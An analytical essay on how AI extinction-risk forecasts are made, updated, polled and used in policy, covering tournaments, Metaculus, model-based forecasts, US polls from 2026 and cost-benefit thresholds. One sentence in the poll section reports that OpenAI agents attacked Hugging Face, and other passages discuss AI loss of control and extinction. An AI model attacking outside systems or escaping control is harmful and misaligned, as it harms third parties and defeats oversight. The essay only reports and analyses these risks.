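Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. The no-change rule would give human extinction a probability of zero, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone can judge how likely an unprecedented disaster is.

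The scores also don't help anyone choose between the experts' 3% for extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%, because accuracy wasn't correlated with long-run risk estimates. But the institute's test could have missed a modest link. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Noise in the scores also makes real correlations look smaller. If only half the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would look like 0.14, which is within the range chance can easily produce.

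Forecasters had underestimated AI before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both predicted too little progress, and scores on tests such as MATH landed in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the same direction probably mean that forecasters have been revising their views too little.

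### How large a change a surprise justifies

How much a surprising result about AI should raise an estimate of extinction risk depends on how closely the result is linked to that risk. An example shows this, using the superforecasters' median forecasts of 0.38% for extinction from AI and 2.3% for the olympiad result. The other numbers in the example are invented.

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress will be fast and an 80% chance that it will be slow. They put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1.5% if progress is fast and 0.1% if it is slow:

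20% × 1.5% + 80% × 0.1% = 0.38%

They also think a gold medal by mid-2025 has a 9% chance if progress is fast and a 0.625% chance if it is slow, which comes to 2.3% overall. When the medal arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that progress is fast:

(20% × 9%) / 2.3% ≈ 78%

The forecaster keeps the same risk for each kind of progress, but now gives much more weight to the fast kind:

78% × 1.5% + 22% × 0.1% ≈ 1.2%

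The risk has roughly tripled. But another forecaster could start with the same 0.38% and the same 2.3%, and have good reason to change much less:

| Link between the medal and fast progress | Chance of the medal if fast | Chance of the medal if slow | Chance of fast progress afterwards | Extinction risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9% | 0.625% | 78% | 1.2% |
| Weak | 3.5% | 2% | 30% | 0.53% |
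| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | 20% | 0.38% |

The medal surprises all three forecasters equally. The third might think that solving olympiad problems shows nothing about how fast AI will improve at anything else.

The medal's effect on the forecast also depends on how much the forecaster thinks the speed of progress affects the risk. If the first forecaster had put the risk at 0.5% with fast progress and 0.35% with slow progress, their overall estimate would still have started at 0.38%, but the medal would have raised it only to 0.47%. More medals couldn't raise it above 0.5% unless the forecaster also came to see fast progress as more dangerous.

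Failure to win a medal should have lowered the estimate slightly, from 0.38% to 0.36% in the strong case. Few people would make such a small correction. But someone who raises their forecast after every surprise and leaves it alone in quiet periods will become more worried over time even if the evidence is balanced.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters how advances in AI would change the risk of an epidemic. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. When the experts assumed that AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, the median rose to 1.5%. A result that bears directly on how a disaster might happen can thus justify a fivefold increase in a forecast.

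General progress in AI seems to matter less, at least in forecasts made by AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models. The institute had each model predict the top score on a broad index of AI capabilities six months later, then told it to assume a moderately good result, at the 75th percentile of its own prediction. Under that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise AIRO's overall figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

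Both exercises measure beliefs about the link, and the actual link could be stronger or weaker. AIRO's forecasts also aren't independent of earlier ones, because the models' training data probably included reports of the XPT's results. AIRO's median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, close to the 12% from the XPT's AI experts, while LEAP's experts gave 5% on a similar question.

### Forecasters who saw the progress coming

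Some people who forecast AI's progress in 2025 got much closer. Epoch AI, a research group, checked the answers of 421 people who had taken a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI. Most had found it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
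| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

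The comparison with the XPT isn't entirely fair, because this group was forecasting only one year ahead instead of almost three. They had also seen ChatGPT and its successors. A few weeks after the survey opened, the organisers added the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. People who answered after that had a much easier question.

The forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory. Their error on revenue may have come partly from the question, which gave a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI estimates the true starting point was about $6.4 billion, but even people who started there and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high",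 which it did. That rating bears more directly on catastrophe than a mathematics score does, although it depends on the company's own judgement.

Three-quarters of the group put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction above 10%, while 38% of AI researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round put it at 10% or more. The group was too one-sided to test whether worried people understand AI better, and the XPT's more varied sample had shown no such pattern. Within the group, people who expected AI to do every task better than humans by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

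If everyone responds sensibly to rapid AI progress, forecasts should rise most among those who expected it least. Someone who forecast 40% on FrontierMath and then saw 40.7% had little reason to change their other forecasts, including for extinction, while a superforecaster who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance had much more reason to. On LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact, superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which fits this pattern.

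### A forecast that people can change every day

Surveys record forecasts at one point in time, whereas forecasting websites record how forecasts change from day to day. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and revise it at any time. The site publishes a community forecast, which is the median of users' answers with more weight on recent ones.

jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, posted one of the site's longest-running questions on the subject. A database of estimates compiled by Aird (2020) records a median of 1% and a mean of 8% on 3 July 2019. In early 2025, after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and many other releases, the median on Metaculus was again 1%, and in autumn 2025 it was still 1%. The forecast did move in between, because people who quoted it at other times gave figures of 0.3%, 0.5% and 2%. None of those changes lasted.

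The median was 1% in both 2019 and early 2025, but the two figures may not be comparable. In 2019 the lowest probability the site accepted was apparently 1%, and it later accepted 0.1%. If so, the 2019 median was at the minimum, and some forecasters may have wanted to enter a much lower number. By early 2025 the middle half of the answers ran from 0.1% to 8%. Forecasters could therefore have come to think the risk was higher after 2019 without any change in the median.

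The participants also changed. The question had 1,285 forecasters in early 2025 and about 1,800 by the autumn, and newcomers count for more because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. Some people update often, some join after a dramatic news story, and some entered a number years ago and never came back, so the series is neither a panel nor a repeated cross-section.

The newer Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) shows how a change in the median can mislead. The median was 1% in October 2024, when the mean was 13.2%, and 2% a year later. But the number of forecasters also doubled, from 70 to 142, so the newcomers could account for the whole increase even if none of the original 70 changed their minds.

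AIRO has a similar problem. The institute plans to use the four eligible models that score highest on the capabilities index, with no more than one from each family. When a company releases a powerful new model, the forecasts may change because the release is news about AI, or because the new model replaces one of the forecasters. To separate the two effects, the institute could keep collecting forecasts from the old models for a while, giving them the same news as the new ones.

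Another set of Metaculus questions did move after ChatGPT came out. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives forecasts for 2100 made in June 2022 and September 2023, with more weight on users with good track records. Catastrophe means much the same as in the XPT, and near extinction means the population also falls by at least 95% within 25 years.

| Cause | Catastrophe, 2022 | Catastrophe, 2023 | Near extinction, 2022 | Near extinction, 2023 |
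|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Both forecasts for AI doubled. If users had become gloomier in general, or if Metaculus had changed how it combined all its forecasts, the forecasts of near extinction from the other two causes would probably have risen too. News about AI is therefore the most likely explanation. But with only two dates, we can't tell whether the change followed ChatGPT in November 2022, GPT-4 in March 2023 or the public warnings by researchers that spring. The people answering the AI questions may also have changed between the two dates.

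A 3.39% chance of near extinction from AI is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction from any cause, because extinction requires that nobody is left alive. On a related Metaculus question, users gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, about 95% below today's level. Multiplying 3.39% by 22% gives about a 0.7% chance of extinction from AI, which is below the 1% for all causes.

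Metaculus users have also worried about the scoring. One joked that the best strategy is to enter the lowest possible number, since a forecaster who is wrong about extinction won't be around to lose points. Another estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the site would still exist in 2100 and that the user would be alive and still care about the points. The points therefore give forecasters almost no reason either to cheat or to think hard about the question.

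### Polls and the warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). At about the same time Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." By 10 September other prominent researchers had backed the warning, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

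Hubinger's number was one person's judgement, and critics attacked it for that reason. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggested that people who find the question too complicated just make up a number. Christiano made a similar point about his own estimates in 2019, in a remark quoted by Aird, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the 10% sounds scientific but is not based on any data. Shendruk also restated it as a risk "by 2030", although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. A reader who took the earlier deadline literally would think Hubinger was far more alarmed than he was.

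A personal statement like this can still be a reason to change a forecast, if the speaker may know something that others don't. But people who already knew that many AI safety researchers held such views learned less from it than people hearing it for the first time. The public might therefore be expected to react more than specialists, and several pollsters questioned Americans within weeks. This is how their results compare with earlier ones:

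| When | Pollster or publisher | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | Same question | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | YouGov | Same question | 36% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo and YouGov | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
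| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Late September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The results for October 2025 and June 2026 are 26 points apart, even though both came before the warnings, so the rise from 27% in June to 73% in September may not mean that fear of extinction nearly tripled. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the 27% figure, which comes from registered voters, whereas Yahoo and YouGov surveyed all adults. That difference is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap. The wording and the answer options probably matter more.

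Many people will also agree with almost any statement about AI. In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61% also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have said both. These answers can be consistent, since people can lose control of a machine less intelligent than they are, or consider two incompatible futures "somewhat likely". Still, people evidently don't commit to much when they call something "somewhat likely".

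The September questions were easier to agree with than YouGov's. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can be very concerned about that. In the Politico poll, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), respondents chose between levels of risk. The 63% includes 26 points from people who called the risk "moderate", which may mean 5% to some people and 50% to others. Only 17% considered the destruction of humanity "almost certain".

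Offering a middle option can also change how many people appear to want a pause. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. About two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many of the people who wanted a pause in the first poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered it.

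Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the warnings. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September the figure was 53%, so the warnings had no visible effect on this answer. They may still have changed what people think about extinction, since AI can seem harmless in daily life and dangerous in the long run.

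YouGov's question is the best one for measuring the effect because pollsters have used the same words since 2023. YouGov asked it of 20,810 adults in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) repeated it with 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that concern fell to 36% by late 2024. That fall is too large to be chance, and it happened while AI was improving quickly. Concern rose again in YouGov's polls during 2025. In March 2026 YouGov asked instead about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. That result can't be the "before" figure for the warnings, because respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

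Even if pollsters repeated the original question, they would need a comparison from shortly before September 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI were already getting worse that year, especially among young adults. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Other alarming news came out in September, including reports about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If pollsters find more fear of extinction than in 2025, some of the increase may have come before the warnings, and some may have had a different cause.

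## What a repeated tournament would show, and how to use one result

If a new team repeated the XPT and the AI experts' median for extinction from AI rose from 3% to 6%, chance alone might explain the increase. The spread of the 2022 forecasts gives a rough idea of how far apart two medians can be when nobody's opinion has changed.

### Five parts of one answer

Differences in format or recruitment tend to multiply forecasts, for instance by halving or tripling them. It is therefore easier to work with logarithms, in which 10% becomes −1, 1% becomes −2 and 0.1% becomes −3, so that each whole step is a factor of ten. A simple model of one person's answer is:

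log₁₀(answer) = opinion + format + group + person + error

"Opinion" is what a typical specialist would say on that date in some standard format, and "format" is how much using a different format changes the answer. "Group" is the average difference between the people the organisers recruited and specialists in general. "Person" is how far one participant differs from the rest of the group. "Error" is how much the answer would change if the organisers asked again next week.

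For example, suppose specialists typically put the risk at 1%, which is −2 on a base-10 log scale. The format halves answers (−0.3), the organisers have recruited unusually worried people (+0.5), and this participant is a little calmer than the others (−0.2) but gloomier than usual that day (+0.1). The total is −1.9, so the participant writes about 1.3%.

Recruiting more people averages out the last two terms, but the format and group terms remain because they affect everyone in the tournament. A single tournament also can't separate those effects from opinion. For example, unusually worried members of a calm profession could give the same median as typical members of a worried profession.

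### How far apart two medians can be by chance

The XPT had 32 AI experts. Suppose their answers follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds are within a factor of ten of the middle. The standard error, which measures how much the median would vary from one sample to another, is then:

1.253 × 1 / √32 ≈ 0.22

The difference between two independent medians has a standard error √2 times that of one median, or 0.31. In 95% of cases the difference will be less than 1.96 × 0.31 = 0.61, a factor of about four. So two tournaments with different experts could easily get medians of 3% and 10% even if expert opinion hadn't changed.

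The real answers were more spread out. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or lower and a quarter put it at 12% or higher. If the answers followed a normal curve, that gap would imply a standard deviation of about 1.25. With the 29 experts who answered the question, the factor rises from four to more than six.

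Even this is only approximate, because the answers are skewed. The median is twelve times the lower quartile, but the upper quartile is only four times the median. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) shows far greater skew among all the tournament's participants. Converted from yearly risks to total risk up to 2100, its figures for extinction from AI are about 0.0001% at the 5th percentile, 1% at the median and 37% at the 95th percentile. The median is about 10,000 times the 5th percentile, while the 95th percentile is only 37 times the median.

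Skewed answers weaken the approximation because the 1.253 is correct only for a normal curve. The general formula for a large sample is:

standard error of the median = 1 / (2 × density at the median × √n)

The density measures how closely the answers cluster around the median. A few answers of one in a billion greatly increase the standard deviation without changing that density, so a calculation based on the standard deviation can make the median look less stable than it is. If few people answer near the median, the same calculation can make it look too stable. The median also moves in jumps because people tend to answer in round numbers.

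The 95% intervals published for the XPT's medians offer a check. The interval for AI experts, from 0.49% to 10%, is somewhat wider than the normal curve implies. These are the results of each method:

| Basis of the calculation | People | Standard error of one median | Factor between two medians (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed standard deviation of 1 | 32 | 0.22 | 4.1 |
| AI experts' quartiles | 29 | 0.29 | 6.4 |
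| AI experts' published interval | 29 | 0.33 | 8.4 |
| Superforecasters' published interval | 88 | 0.22 | 4.2 |

A rise from 3% to 6% is well within the range for AI experts in every row. If each tournament used new experts, the median would have to rise to about 20% or fall below 0.5% before chance became an unlikely explanation. The superforecasters' range is about as wide as the one in the first row, although there were 88 of them, because their answers differed by larger factors than that row assumes.

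Larger tournaments would help, but precision improves slowly with size. Based on the spread implied by the quartiles, each tournament would need about 210 AI experts for an observed doubling to fall outside the 95% range, and about 420 for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling.

These calculations also assume that both teams recruit from the same pool in the same way. If differences in recruitment add an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a factor of about 1.6) to each tournament, the range based on the quartiles grows from 6.4-fold to about 9.5-fold. Even thousands of participants would not remove this recruitment error.

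### What changes when the same people return

If the same experts take part again, the organisers can compare each person's new answer with their old one. The group and person terms cancel, leaving only error and any change of opinion. The spread of individual changes depends on r, the correlation between the logarithms of people's first and second answers:

standard deviation of changes = standard deviation of answers × √(2 × (1 − r))

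With 29 returning experts and the spread from the quartiles, the typical change could appear to be this large by chance:

| Correlation between first and second answers | Apparent change (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.7-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.3-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.8-fold |

At a correlation of 0.9, a doubling would be good evidence that these experts had changed their minds, but nobody knows the real correlation for extinction forecasts. If only 15 of the 29 returned, the range at 0.9 would widen to 2.3-fold, and those 15 might not be typical of the rest.

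The organisers should publish the median of the individual changes, which can differ from the change in the median. They should also say how many people gave the same number both times. If 20 of 29 did, the median change would be zero, whether those people had reconsidered the question or remembered their answer.

### Designing a repeat that could separate the causes

No single comparison can separate all five terms, but several comparisons within one tournament could separate most of them:

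| Part of the design | What the organisers compare | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and format | New answers with those from 2022 | Changes that the question's wording can't explain |
| Returning participants | Each person's answers in the two tournaments | Change of opinion, plus error |
| New participants, recruited as in 2022 | Their answers with those of returning participants | The effect of who takes part |
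| Randomly assigned formats | Answers from people in the same group | The effect of format |
| The same question again after a few weeks | Each person's two answers | Error |
| Control questions | Answers that news should not have changed | Differences in people or in how they use the scale |

Some things will change between tournaments even if the wording of the questions doesn't. A question about the risk by 2100 covers fewer years each time, so the organisers should also ask about a period of fixed length, such as the next 75 years. Participants will also know more about earlier forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the XPT's published medians could anchor forecasts in any future tournament, especially under reciprocal scoring. This method rewards people for predicting one another's answers, and the easiest prediction is that others will repeat what they said last time.

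A second median of 3% could mean that opinion is stable or that people copied the first result. To help tell which, the organisers could show the 2022 medians to a random half of the new participants and ask the others whether they already knew them. They could also pay only some participants for predicting others' answers. If those participants' own forecasts were closer to the old medians than everyone else's, the payments would probably be part of the reason.

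The comparison between returning and new participants has a weakness too, because the returning ones have already spent months arguing about these questions. A difference between the groups could come from that experience or from recruitment. But if both groups' forecasts rise by the same factor, a real change of opinion is the most likely explanation. If only the new participants' median is higher than in 2022, the organisers probably recruited people who were more worried.

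Testing formats on experts would require many more of them. With 29 experts split between two formats, chance alone could produce a 14-fold difference. An effect as large as the public's 750,000-fold drop would still be obvious, but a threefold effect would probably go unnoticed. The organisers should randomise experts and superforecasters separately, since the model's single format term would be wrong if the format affected one group more. They would also need four versions to separate the effect of the "1 in X" scale from that of the examples. Only people who got the original version could be compared with the 2022 participants, so more people should get that version than any other.

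A good control question would ask for the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The superforecasters' median was 0.0043% by 2100, and little has happened since 2022 to change it. Suppose a new group doubles that forecast to 0.0086% and also doubles the AI forecast, from 0.38% to 0.76%. News about AI would be a poor explanation for both increases, because it should not make asteroids more dangerous. The organisers could divide the AI increase by the natural-causes increase, get a ratio of 1, and report no change specific to AI. If only the AI forecast doubled, it would be less plausible that the new group was simply gloomier in general.

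Dividing by the control brings in the errors in people's answers about asteroids. If answers to the two questions are equally spread out on the logarithmic scale, the division reduces random variation only when their correlation is above 0.5. The organisers could use results from 2022 to decide in advance whether to adjust for the control and by how much.

Fixing the analysis in advance stops the organisers from choosing the most interesting result afterwards, though it doesn't identify any of the five terms. Grilo found that the mean yearly risk of extinction from AI was 22 times the geometric mean, even after leaving out the seven people who answered zero. A team that reported one kind of average in 2022 and the other in the repeat could therefore report a very large change even if the forecasts had stayed the same. With 20 separate comparisons, one would be expected to fall outside its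 95% range even if nothing had changed. The plan should therefore specify the main question, the group, the average, the treatment of zeros and the smallest change the organisers would treat as meaningful.

### Whether governments should rely on the numbers

A well-designed repeat of the tournament would show how reproducible the forecasts are, not how accurate they are. Shendruk objects to running it again because "a fresher hunch is still just a hunch." On this view, combining many experts' answers only turns many baseless numbers into one.

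Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. The second is to calculate it from a trusted theory. Astronomers combine both for asteroids, estimating the chance of a huge impact from thousands of small ones and the relationship between size and frequency. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Only the third is available for extinction from AI, which has no similar past events and no trusted theory.

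Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the more accurate one had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

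Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one may get easier ones. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. The XPT asked far fewer, so nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from the scores.

Their case against using the forecasts in policy is also political. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and that a number the forecaster can't explain is not a reason. They don't object to companies using such forecasts privately or to academics studying them. They also want forecasters to publish their reasoning, and they praise the XPT for doing so.

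Later findings weaken some of their advice. They advised anyone who did use the numbers to prefer the superforecasters', because research had found that forecasting specialists outperform subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute has since found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. It also found that medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which counts against Shendruk's claim that combining answers is pointless. However, forecasters could learn something about the answers to those questions. A median removes errors that differ between people, but if everyone exaggerates extinction risk, the median will be too high.

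Replacing surveys with models wouldn't necessarily produce more consistent numbers. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. In one case, two sets of researchers estimated the risk of laboratory work on modified influenza starting a pandemic by multiplying the chance that a worker gets infected by the chance that the infection then escapes. Their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues found no single best method. They recommend wider use of structured expert elicitation, in which organisers follow a set procedure for collecting and combining judgements.

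Karger accepts that the experts and superforecasters might both be wrong, but he still thinks their forecasts are useful. He told Rodriguez and Harris that people who debate policy already rely on forecasts without stating them. People at hearings and workshops on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly any of them say how large they think it is. With published figures, a participant can say "I am much less concerned than the people in this report" and explain why.

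The critics' own essay supports this point. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. That implies a threshold of around 0.015%, so they evidently have at least a rough idea of what a low risk would be. By that threshold, they would not consider even the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% optimistic, which readers could not have learned from words like "speculative" and "unlikely".

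Karger also compares the forecasts with surveys of expected inflation, which economists have repeated since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly convincing, because governments publish monthly inflation figures that show which forecasters were right, and nothing similar exists for extinction. Repeated surveys could still track changes in belief, but if each one recruits 30 new experts, the differences between surveys will mostly reflect who happened to be recruited. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, would serve Karger's purpose better.

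### One decision and the probabilities that would change it

A government doesn't always need an accurate probability. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention, even if future generations count for nothing. They rely mainly on published guesses such as Ord's, and call those about AI the most speculative. But they point out that a risk often only has to exceed "some low value" to justify the spending.

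Analysts can calculate that value for a particular decision. Suppose the US government is considering a $1 billion programme that would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 to 99% of its current level. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* gives the inputs for such a calculation.

 That analysis uses the superforecasters' 0.73% for a catastrophe by 2050 and assumes that exactly 10% of Americans would die, or about 37.5 million people. It values each life at $7 million, near the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses. It also discounts future benefits by 3% a year, which makes a benefit in 2050 worth about 44% as much as one in 2022:

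0.73% × 37.5 million × $7 million × 1% × 0.44 ≈ $8.4 billion

The benefit is proportional to the probability, so it equals the programme's $1 billion cost when the probability is about 0.087%, or 1 in 1,150. The programme is worth its cost at any higher probability, so the superforecasters' 0.73% and the AI experts' 5% lead to the same decision, although the experts' figure is about seven times the superforecasters'.

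More expensive policies have higher thresholds. The costs and effects in this table are invented:

| Policy | Cost | Reduction in risk | Worth it above | At 0.73% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small programme | $1 billion | 1% | 0.087% | Yes | Yes |
| Large programme | $20 billion | 1% | 1.7% | No | Yes |
| Strict limits on AI development | $2 trillion | 50% | 3.5% | No | Yes |

For the small programme, chance differences between samples of superforecasters hardly matter, because their median is more than eight times the threshold. A change of format could matter if it lowered their answers more than eightfold. For the strict limits, even the choice of experts could reverse the decision, since a new group could easily give 3% instead of 5%. The objection that the numbers are too unreliable is therefore much stronger against expensive restrictions than against cheap precautions.

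The thresholds would be lower if the calculation included deaths abroad, catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, or the loss of future generations. They would be higher if the policies worked less well. If the small programme reduced the risk by only 0.1% instead of 1%, its threshold would rise to 0.87%, and the superforecasters' figure would be too low to justify the programme. The 1% is as much a guess as the probability, and an error in either has the same effect on the result.

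Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The small programme would meet that standard if, for example, it also prevented $1 billion of ordinary cybercrime. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. If they are right, no probability could justify the strict limits as a way to reduce the risk, and a higher probability would strengthen the case against the limits.

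One reader of their essay replied that someone who thinks the risk can't be estimated should find it just as hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also wanted policies to be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high. A programme that is far too small might fail that test.

Forecasters could help more with this decision if organisers asked about the policy itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends such conditional questions, because an official can learn little from a bare probability about whether a particular action would change it. An organiser could ask each person for the risk with the programme and without it. Dividing one answer by the other would cancel much of the effect of the question format, the group and the individual forecaster, just as comparing someone's old and new answers does. The ratio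 might still reflect what people think the organisers expect, and the government would still need a rough idea of the overall risk. For the small programme, the government would only need to know whether that risk was above or below about 1 in 1,000.
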